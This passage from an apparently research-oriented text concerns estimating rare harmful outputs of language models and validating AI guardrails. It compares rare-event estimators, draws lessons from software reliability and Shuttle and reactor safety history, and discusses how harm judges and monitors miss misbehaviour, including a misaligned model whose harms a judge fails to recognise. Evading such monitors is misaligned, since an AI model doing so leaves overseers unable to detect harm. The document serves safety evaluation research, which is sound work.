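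Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The models always output their highest-ranked token, and the rare event was outputting one particular token. The inputs came from eight distributions, including English words, Spanish text and hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to find the correct probabilities.

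They compared four estimators:

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** uses gradients to make helpful tokens more common at each position, treating the positions separately.
- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** changes an input step by step, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together.
- **Gaussian Logit Difference** fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.
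- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** recombines parts of the activations from different inputs.

The two importance samplers did best, followed by the activation methods, and all four beat plain sampling. But the scoring helped the importance samplers. Wu and Hilton used Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, where a positive b turns every zero into a positive number. They chose a, b and c using other tokens whose correct probabilities they knew. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer in practice would not have the correct probabilities this adjustment requires.

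### How Quadratic Logit Decomposition works

QLD starts from the activations at the end of the network, just before the model converts them into a score for each token. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations.
2. Rescale them so that the components have equal variance and no correlation with one another, which statisticians call whitening.
3. Choose a direction that favours the target token, and split each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
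4. Combine the a from every input with the b from every input, and calculate the share of the n² combinations in which the target token comes first.

A set of 65,536 inputs gives about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of inputs Wu and Hilton used to find the correct answers. The software can calculate the share without running the model on each combination.

This only works if a and b are independent, and whitening doesn't ensure that. Suppose a and b are each extreme on one input in 1,000, equally often high and low, and the target token comes first only when both are high. QLD estimates the probability of this as (1/2,000)², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. But a and b might always be extreme on the same inputs, with unrelated signs. They would still be uncorrelated, but both would be high on one input in 4,000, a thousand times as often as QLD estimates. If they were never extreme on the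 same input, the correct probability would be zero, and QLD's estimate would be too high.

### Splitting inside the network

Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to the same activations. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), starts with 2,000 whitened activations and scores each by how far the target token leads or trails its strongest competitor. Each stage keeps the top 40 per cent, copies them, and moves the copies at random for 900 steps, rejecting any move that would take a copy's score below the current cut-off. Each stage keeps 40 per cent, so a one-in-a-million event takes about 15 stages.

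The method assumes a distribution for the activations, which the random moves follow. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution for each component, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does. They still treat the components as independent. This assumption is similar to QLD's but easier to change.

They tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions, using 256 target tokens per combination, each with a correct probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They chose the settings on more common tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which a developer could measure directly. The next table gives the average loss under two versions of their scoring rule, the balanced one (α = 1.5) and one that penalises underestimates more (α = 2).

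| Loss | Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Balanced | QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Balanced | ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Balanced | MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Underestimates cost more | GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Underestimates cost more | QLD | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Underestimates cost more | ITGIS | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
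| Underestimates cost more | MHIS | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

Under the balanced loss, GA-AMLS is clearly best in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with QLD in the two-layer model. An estimator that was off by a factor of about 110 on every token would have a balanced loss of 17, and one off by a factor of about 1,300 would have a loss of 67. A few very bad estimates can dominate the average, so these factors are not typical errors.

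QLD performs best in all three models when the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily, because it usually overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. Under this loss, an underestimate by a factor of 11 and an overestimate by a factor of about 7,000 can both give a loss of 7.9. Parulekar and Liu conclude that QLD's errors might be preferable in an audit of catastrophic risks, while a developer who wants to avoid false alarms might prefer GA-AMLS.

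QLD doesn't reliably err on the side of overestimating, though. On the hexadecimal inputs, its average loss in the two-layer model was about 14,600, so it must have badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens. Overestimates couldn't have produced a loss that large, because no correct probability in the test was below 10⁻⁹. An estimate could therefore be too high by a factor of at most a billion, which would give a loss of only about 20.

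The importance samplers do much worse here than in Wu and Hilton's comparison, partly because Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates. For the rarest tokens, both samplers often fail to find any input that makes the model output the token, so their estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD software, which improved QLD's results.

### Which method does better near one in a million

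The correct probabilities in this test are also estimates. A one-in-a-billion token should come first about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of 48 per cent. The error is 1.5 per cent for a one-in-a-million token, which should come first about 4,300 times. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated the comparison for groups of tokens with different counts.

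In the group with at least 2,000 appearances, which covers probabilities from about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, the balanced losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 13 | 89 | 31 |
| QLD | 14 | 15 | 10 |

GA-AMLS's advantage comes from rarer tokens. For a developer with a one-in-a-million threshold, QLD did better in the two larger models even when both kinds of error counted equally. QLD is also much faster, taking about 1.3 seconds per estimate in the two-layer model, compared with almost seven minutes for GA-AMLS.

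### Repeating the estimate gives the same error

To see how much of the error was random, Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on each of 264 tokens. For GA-AMLS, the median standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 in the base-10 logarithm, a factor of about 1.3. The average error varied far more from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 depending on the model and inputs, or a factor of 5 to about 1,300. For QLD, those factors were about 4 to 63, not counting its general tendency to overestimate. Run-to-run noise never accounted for more than 1.2 per cent of the total variance, so a developer who repeated an estimate and got nearly the same answer would have learned very little about its accuracy.

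The usual checks on the random moves didn't reveal the problem either. Even in runs that badly underestimated the probability, the software accepted about the expected share of moves, and the scores were no longer correlated with earlier values after tens of steps, far fewer than the 900 available.

The assumed distribution is a better explanation. Parulekar and Liu varied it for 12 hexadecimal tokens in the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. Almost none were that low with the heaviest tails they tried, compared with 8 per cent (one token) at their standard setting, 50 per cent with lighter tails and 92 per cent with a bell curve. Letting the components be extreme together, instead of treating them as independent, removed the remaining failure. The choice made much less difference on two other input distributions.

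On these tokens, GA-AMLS with a bell curve would usually have made an error at least as large as the one in the running example. A developer who didn't know the correct answers would have had to choose the tails some other way.

Another difficulty is that the moves can produce activations that no text would cause. Fitting the distribution to activations from real inputs makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The test inputs also had independent tokens, unlike ordinary prompts, whose words depend heavily on one another. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their results hold for models of modern size.

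### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Other researchers have studied larger models by estimating less extreme probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fix a request and estimate how often the model's random responses to it are harmful. They began with 313 harmful requests from a public safety test, without any tricks to get past the models' safeguards, and used another language model to judge the responses. The table shows the share of requests for which each model gave at least one harmful response.

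| Model | One response, always picking the top token | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most of these failures are too rare to find by testing one response per request. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate their probabilities with fewer samples. They sample responses from a deliberately less safe version of the same model, then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

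The weights can vary enormously because they multiply over tokens. If the altered model makes every token of a 200-token response five per cent more likely, it makes the whole response about 17,000 times more likely. Angell and colleagues reduce this variation by blending the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and they can also return to the original model after the opening tokens. If the altered model writes only the first 20 tokens, the same five per cent difference makes the response about 2.7 times more likely, because every later token contributes a ratio of exactly 1.

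Strengthening the alteration produces more harmful responses but moves the altered model further from the original. The researchers choose the balance automatically by trying many settings on a tenth of the requests and selecting the one with the lowest predicted variance. They then use that setting for all the estimates.

According to the paper, this method matches plain counting while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Plain counting with 500 samples would miss a one-in-10,000 response 95 per cent of the time. The method also worked on two milder failures, flattering the user and making up facts. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

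The experiment can't confirm much about probabilities below 10⁻⁴, because the reference for each request is a count over 10,000 responses. At a true probability of 10⁻³, the expected count is ten, and a count of ten gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly half to nearly twice the observed rate. At 10⁻⁴, the expected count is only one. The comparison also excludes requests with a count of zero, which can make accurate estimates look too low. For example, a request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a ten per cent chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 tries. If it produces one, the reference is 10⁻⁴, and a perfect estimate looks ten times too low.

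The paper reports much smaller estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4's response to an offensive request. That figure is too small to check with any realistic number of samples. It could be correct, or the altered model could have missed the original model's most likely way of giving a harmful response.

### A judge's mistakes set a floor

Counting and importance sampling both measure how often the judge calls a response harmful. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, the estimate will be about one in 10,000, a hundred times too high, however many samples the developer takes.

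A judge with that error rate would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses for 63 per cent of requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower rate. If all its flagged responses were false alarms, equally likely on every request, an error rate of about one in 50,000 would explain the 17.9 per cent. This is still 20 times one in a million. A developer could have people read the flagged responses to remove false alarms, but they wouldn't find the harmful responses that the judge missed. Angell and colleagues point out that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful behaviour that a judge fails to recognise.

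### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, another method from 2026, also uses an original model and a less safe version of it. It blends the two models' logits, the scores from which each model calculates its token probabilities, instead of weighting the responses. A blend of 0 is the less safe model, and a blend of 1 is the original. The developer measures how often blends in between comply with a harmful request, then extends the trend to 1.

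Suppose the model complies 10 per cent of the time at a blend of 0.5, 3.2 per cent at 0.6 and 1 per cent at 0.7. The base-10 logarithm of the rate falls by about 0.5 at each step, so the estimate at a blend of 1, three steps later, is 10⁻³·⁵, about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The method's developers found that the logarithm followed a roughly straight line once the rate was well below 1, but they have no theory that guarantees this.

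One test of Logit Path Extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, and standard harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The model complied with some of these requests at least once in 100,000 attempts and never complied with the others. A method's score was the chance that it gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request from the first group than to one from the second. Logit Path Extrapolation matched plain counting's score with up to 30 times fewer responses.

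That saving applies to ranking requests, and the score doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Dividing every estimate by 1,000 would leave the order and therefore the score unchanged, but a guardrail that compared the estimates with a fixed threshold would make very different decisions. The two groups are also imprecise near the limit, since a request with a compliance rate of 10⁻⁵ has a 37 per cent chance of producing no compliant response in 100,000 attempts.

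Logit Path Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampler drew from the fully altered model, without the blending and automatic selection that Angell and colleagues used to reduce variance. The test therefore doesn't show that Logit Path Extrapolation would beat their version.

Both methods can fail if the two models tend to cause harm in different ways. Suppose the original model answers a harmful request openly one time in a million, but writes the same information into a story one time in 10,000. If the altered model nearly always answers openly, blending in more of it makes open answers more common, but not stories. The trend then gives an estimate near one in a million, about a hundred times too low. An importance sampler would give a similar estimate if it never drew a story.

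A developer can get a lower bound on the original model's failure rate by limiting how many times more likely the altered model can make any complete response than the original does. If the limit is 1,000 and the altered model fails ten per cent of the time, the original must fail at least once in 10,000 responses on average. The limit has to cover the whole response, because a limit of two on each of 100 tokens allows a total factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Like a search for harmful explanations, a lower bound can justify blocking the model but not releasing it.

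### From one request to many

A very low estimate for one wording of a request is poor evidence about other wordings, and users will send many requests that the developer never tested. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Phi-4 had an estimated harmful response rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² on one offensive request, but a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ on the worst paraphrase of it. In a direct check on 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered each original request and its worst paraphrase 100 times. It gave at least one harmful response to 11 per cent of the original requests and 61 per cent of the worst paraphrases.

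*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, forecasts rare behaviours by studying the requests most likely to produce them. For each test request, the researchers estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They find that the highest elicitation probabilities follow a power law in the number of requests, so they can extend the trend from a small test to a much larger deployment. For example, if the highest probability rose from 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests to 10⁻⁵ among 1,000, a simple power law would put it at about 10⁻² among a million.

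Their forecasts covered behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power, and extended to up to 1,000 times as many requests as the test. But measuring each elicitation probability by repeated sampling took a lot of computation, so, as Angell and colleagues note, the forecasters sometimes used the probability of one particular harmful response written in advance. This can be far below the total probability of a harmful response. If a model could give the same harmful answer in 1,000 equally likely wordings, the probability of any one wording would be a thousandth of the total. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates instead.

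They also made a simpler forecast from their paraphrases. If F is the share of requests with a risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n independent requests has a higher risk is

1 − Fⁿ

If one request in 100 has a risk above t, the chance that at least one of 100 requests exceeds t is 63 per cent. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 per cent of their 7,725 paraphrases and found that it predicted the worst risks in the other 70 per cent well. The test was fairly easy, because they divided the paraphrases at random, so most requests had versions in both parts. The formula also can't predict a risk higher than the highest one in the evaluation set. If no request in that set exceeds t, the estimate of F is 1, and the predicted chance of exceeding t is zero for any number of new requests.

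A power law can forecast risks beyond the test data, but only if the worst requests in deployment continue the trend from the test. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) studies a case where they don't. Most tasks in its experiments are benign, but a small group has a high failure rate, and a small test usually contains no tasks from that group. If one task in 10,000 belonged to the group, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, while a deployment of 30,000 tasks would include three on average.

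The paper adds fine-tuning to make a model's failures easier to forecast, and tests this on language models facing adversarial prompts and on agents moving through simulated grids with hazards. Forecasts of rare failures improved substantially, and performance on the main tasks stayed the same or improved. This could help a developer who can still train the model, but it doesn't provide a better estimate for a model that can no longer be changed.

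### How far the methods reach

None of these experiments checked a one-in-a-million probability on a model with billions of parameters. In the models with one to four layers, researchers could check probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, but only for a single token and artificial inputs. In larger models, they studied complete responses to realistic requests, but directly counted only events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The largest model, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger.

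Smaller probabilities are hard to check mainly because finding the correct answer takes so much computation. Measuring a one-in-a-million response rate with a relative standard error of ten per cent takes about 100 million responses. The model runs once per token, so responses of 200 tokens would require 20 billion runs for a single request. That is almost five times as many runs as Wu and Hilton used for a whole input distribution, and the model would be thousands of times larger than theirs. The judge would then have to assess all 100 million responses with a false alarm rate well below one in a million.

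Other work from 2026 avoids some of these drawbacks but hasn't solved the problem. Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain to sample complete texts with rare properties, though their experiments measured the readability of stories from a small model. Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Hilton, calculate, without sampling any inputs, how distributions of activations change through a network. Parulekar and Liu report that this method can beat sampling for rare events, but so far it applies to untrained networks with random weights.

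Even the results on tiny models would require a wide safety margin. If an estimator can be a thousand times too low, a developer whose maximum acceptable probability is one in a million can rely only on estimates below 10⁻⁹. The next table compares the methods. For QLD and GA-AMLS, the error factor is one standard deviation of the error across tokens, and the range covers different models and inputs.

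| Method | Largest model tested | Smallest probability checked by counting | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS | 4 layers | 10⁻⁹ | Unbounded for the rarest tokens, where estimates are often zero |
| QLD | 4 layers | 10⁻⁹ | 4 to 63, plus a tendency to overestimate |
| GA-AMLS | 4 layers | 10⁻⁹ | 5 to 1,300 |
| Importance sampling from a less safe model | 14 billion parameters | About 10⁻⁴ | Plotted, with no single figure |
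| Logit Path Extrapolation | 4 billion parameters | About 10⁻⁵ | Not measured by the ranking score |

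## Testing the estimate and allowing for a wrong model

Developers can check an estimated probability against what actually happens, whatever method produced it. Suppose n independent actions of the same kind have all turned out to be harmless. If each had a catastrophe risk of p, the chance of such a clean record was (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the risk:

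p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If the risk were higher than 3/n, at least one catastrophe would have occurred more than 95 per cent of the time.

To bring the limit down to one in a million, a developer needs three million harmless trials. In the running example, ruling out the correct risk of 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 queries of that kind with known outcomes. Confirming the reported 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million. Refuting it could be much quicker, because at the correct risk the first catastrophe would come after about 10,000 trials on average. If the report were right, the chance of seeing any catastrophe by then would be only one in 1,000.

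The limit rises if some trials end badly.

| Catastrophes seen | 95% upper limit | Trials needed for a limit of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |

The trials must also resemble the actions the guardrail will evaluate. Installing the same patch 30,000 times on identical copies of a network provides little evidence about how it would affect other networks. If the trials are real releases, the developer discovers an underestimate only after a catastrophe happens, so most of this evidence has to come from simulations, isolated test systems or milder failures.

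### Checking many forecasts together

Few developers will have 30,000 resolved queries of one kind, but they can pool different kinds and check whether the forecasts are right on average. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, do this for forecasts of quantities such as rainfall. They choose a high threshold and calculate

occurrence ratio = number of times the outcome exceeded the threshold / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it

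They then check whether the ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts were too low. For a guardrail, the developer would count catastrophes instead. If the reports for ten million actions add up to five expected catastrophes and 20 happen, the reports were too low by an overall factor of four.

Allen and colleagues' second check is for severity. For each outcome above the threshold, they calculate its position, from 0 to 1, in the forecast's distribution of outcomes above the threshold. If the forecasts are right, these positions are spread evenly. If too many are near 1, extreme outcomes are worse than the forecasts implied. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster whose probabilities for extreme outcomes are all a thousand times too low still gets the relative probabilities of those outcomes right, and so passes the severity check.

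Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 rainfall forecasts from 112 European weather stations. Two methods of correcting the raw forecasts had nearly the same average score. The method based on a logistic distribution scored about one per cent better, but its tails were too light and it failed badly on heavy rain. The other, based on a distribution designed for extremes, did much better on heavy rain, but a developer who looked only at the average score would have rejected it.

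About one measurement in 200 exceeds 15 millimetres, the highest threshold in that test, so there were roughly 400 cases to check. For a one-in-a-million event, the expected number of cases in the same number of forecasts would be 0.08.

A developer can compare predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour in the same way after releasing a language model. Suppose tests before release predict one harmful response in 100,000 conversations, or 20 in the first two million, but a monitor flags 60. The observed rate is three times the predicted one, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2.3 to 3.9, though the additive error is only 0.00002. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 50,000, false alarms would account for the extra 40. If it has no false alarms but misses half the harmful responses, the true rate is six times the predicted one.

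### What pooling hides

Forecasts can pass both checks and still be wrong every time. In one example from Allen and colleagues, a forecaster in effect tosses a coin and reports either one and a half times the correct probability of an extreme outcome or half of it. For a one-in-a-million event, the reports are 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. They average to the correct value, so the occurrence ratio is 1. The forecasts also pass the severity check, because the forecaster gets the relative probabilities of the extreme outcomes right. Splitting the forecasts by reported value would reveal the errors, because the occurrence ratio would be 0.67 for the high reports and 2 for the low ones.

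Splitting the reports by value doesn't help if a few bad ones have the same value as many good ones. Suppose the Predictor reports 10⁻⁷ for each of 100 million actions and is right about all but 1,000, which each have a risk of 10⁻⁴. The expected number of catastrophes is 10 according to the reports and 10.1 according to the correct risks. The random variation in the count is about three, so nobody could detect the difference. Overestimates can also hide underestimates. If the Predictor also reports a risk of one in 100 for each of ten harmless actions, this offsets the 1,000 underestimates in the expected total.

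Allen and colleagues suggest sorting forecasts into groups by other information and checking each group separately. A developer might group patches by the part of the system each one changes. The groups have to be defined using information available before the outcome, because a group made up of actions that ended in catastrophe would make even perfect forecasts look far too low.

If the 1,000 misjudged actions were all in one group, their risk would no longer be averaged with that of the other actions, but there would still be a 90 per cent chance that none had ended in catastrophe. Ruling out a risk of 10⁻⁴ in that group still takes 30,000 harmless actions. Checking 100 groups at once takes more per group, because some may have had no catastrophes by luck. To be 95 per cent sure that all 100 limits are correct, the developer needs about 76,000 harmless actions in each group.

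### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced this problem long ago with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

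They also considered whether developers could extrapolate from the faults they had already fixed. In one experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six faults. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that rate, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

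Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the ones that remain are harder to find and removing them helps less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They blame the scarcity of failure data and say that a better statistical model could not overcome it.

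They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so developers need a long run without failures after each repair before they can trust the system. Similarly, if developers retrain a Predictor every month, three million harmless trials of last month's version don't directly establish the reliability of this month's.

A one-in-a-million threshold for each action is much easier to test than the aviation requirement. At a tenth of a second per trial, three million trials would take three and a half days. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for systems that act rarely but run quickly in a test. A system that handles one input a day could be tested against their 10⁻⁹ requirement in about 1.3 years.

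Faster computers have since made long simulated tests more practical. Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts then shift to whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results can be trusted. Software can quickly detect whether a test patch has crashed a server, but not as easily whether the patch would let an attacker take over a power grid six months later. If the software misses every catastrophe of that kind, even a billion trials will record none.

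Littlewood and Strigini also deny that their earlier paper set one numerical limit for all software. How much reliability a developer can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. But requirements have risen too. Britain required the protection system of its Sizewell B nuclear reactor to fail at most once in ten million demands, and two decades later the proposed requirement for a new reactor design was 100 times stricter.

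### Adding confidence from outside the test

A record without failures provides a stronger guarantee if the developer already has good reason to think the system is safe. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating careful design and formal proofs as evidence that software might be perfect, rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which they and other reliability researchers helped develop, combines such evidence with test results. It requires only part of a prior and fills in the rest with the assumptions that give the highest estimate of risk.

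Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident that a certain kind of patch can't cause a catastrophe at all, but have no idea how large the risk is if they are wrong. Then n trials end harmlessly. A risk far above 1/n would probably have caused a catastrophe by now, while a risk far below 1/n would add little to the danger. The worst case therefore puts the remaining ten per cent of the prior on a risk of about 1/n. If θ is the engineers' confidence that the patches are perfectly safe, the result is

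chance of catastrophe on the next action ≤ [(1 − θ)/θ] × 1/(en)

where e is about 2.718. With θ = 0.9, about 41,000 harmless trials bring the bound down to one in a million. With θ = 0.5, it takes about 370,000. A Bayesian who started by treating every risk from 0 to 1 as equally plausible would need about a million.

The saving depends on confidence in perfect, or nearly perfect, safety. If the engineers were 90 per cent confident only that the risk was at most 10⁻⁵, the same 41,000 trials would give a bound of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The initial 90 per cent confidence also has to come from something other than the trials. It might come from a mathematical proof, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often "proved" properties of software turn out to be false.

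### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much a flawed argument can matter when the calculated risk is tiny. A risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

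Suppose a report calculates a risk of 10⁻⁹, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The calculated risk contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total, and the possibility of a flawed argument contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated figure. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

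Ord and colleagues argue that a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal got the scrutiny that leading ones get. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals, where mistakes can kill, give the wrong dose about one or two per cent of the time. These rates come from other fields, so they give only a rough idea of how often a risk analysis is wrong.

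An argument with more steps has more chances to contain a mistake. One safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, used about 30 steps to estimate the risk of destroying the Earth at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent.

The analysis contained a flaw, which was discovered after the collider had run for five years. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but anyone able to make the calculation must live on a planet that has survived. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year. Their correction lowered the estimate, although nobody could have known in advance that it would.

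*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider. If the safety argument had even a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall risk could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶.

One objection is that a flaw could make the correct risk lower as well as higher. Ord and colleagues answer that when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that no argument can be completely certain, so their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. A second, independent argument can make the estimate more reliable. If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance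 of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

They apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their method was wrong and the report's 10⁻⁹ was right, the weighted average would still be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Allowing for error in a guardrail

Ord and colleagues separate an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For the Scientist AI, the theory includes the claim that old data can constrain predictions about new events, the model includes the prior and its set of hypotheses, and the calculation is the neural network's approximation of the posterior. The error in the running example is in the calculation. If the prior left out the mechanism by which the patch causes harm, even a perfect calculation could give the wrong answer.

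When a Predictor's estimate is 10⁻⁷ and the threshold is 10⁻⁶, the release is acceptable only if possible flaws in the Predictor add less than about 9 × 10⁻⁷ to the risk. If the Predictor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being badly wrong about this kind of action, the risk in those cases must average less than about 9 × 10⁻⁴. A developer could estimate the chance of a bad error by testing the Predictor on problems with known answers. The average risk when such an error occurs is much harder to estimate because it concerns situations the Predictor models badly.

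Adding this allowance to both risks in the log-odds rule can make the guardrail less cautious, much as clipping does. If the estimated risk is 10⁻⁹ when the answer is withheld and 10⁻⁷ when it is released, adding 10⁻⁶ to each cuts the rise in log-odds from 4.6 to 0.094, just under a limit of 0.1. The allowance has to reflect how an error could make releasing the answer more dangerous than withholding it.

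### The Space Shuttle

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger, wrote in his appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

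Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The 95 per cent upper limit on the risk was therefore still about 12 per cent per flight, so the flight record could not have settled the disagreement.

By the time NASA retired the shuttle fleet in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one loss per 68 missions. The engineers' figure of one in 100 was too low by a factor of about 1.5, and the managers' figure by a factor of about 1,500. Two losses are too few for a precise comparison, and the shuttle changed over the years, but a simple 95 per cent interval for the managers' error factor runs from roughly 200 to 5,000. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39 per cent if the engineers' figure had been right.

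In additive terms, the managers' figure was wrong by only about 0.015.

### The WASH-1400 reactor study

The Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, was a much more careful attempt to calculate a small probability. A team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen traced the combinations of failures that could melt a reactor's core and multiplied their probabilities. The final version, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

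The study stated its uncertainty as factors, which suits small probabilities. Its summary gave a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities of accidents and a factor of four for their consequences. In 1978, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the general method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the commission said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

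One accident doesn't show that the estimate was wrong by any particular factor. American power reactors had run for perhaps 500 reactor-years by then, so the study's central figure implied 0.025 expected core melts, and a figure five times as high implied 0.125.

Understated error bounds matter to a decision-maker even if the central estimate is right. Suppose the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, with a 90 per cent chance that the risk is within the stated factor of the central estimate. With a factor of five, the average risk is 1.6 times the central estimate. With a factor of 30 it is 8.5 times, and with a factor of 100 it is about 50 times. The average is higher because possible underestimates add much more to it than possible overestimates subtract.

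A guardrail should therefore compare the average with its threshold. A central estimate of 10⁻⁷ that might be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction has an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. This average is five times a one-in-a-million threshold, even though the central estimate is a tenth of that threshold.

### Acting on the most alarming plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that is less sensitive to the exact weight of each theory. They compare it to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Using the highest harm probability any member gives can't underestimate the risk, as long as the member with the correct theory is still on the committee. Averaging the predictions could let the other members outvote that member.

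The guardrail therefore needs a rule for deciding which theories are plausible enough to keep:

1. Rank the theories by posterior weight.
2. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.
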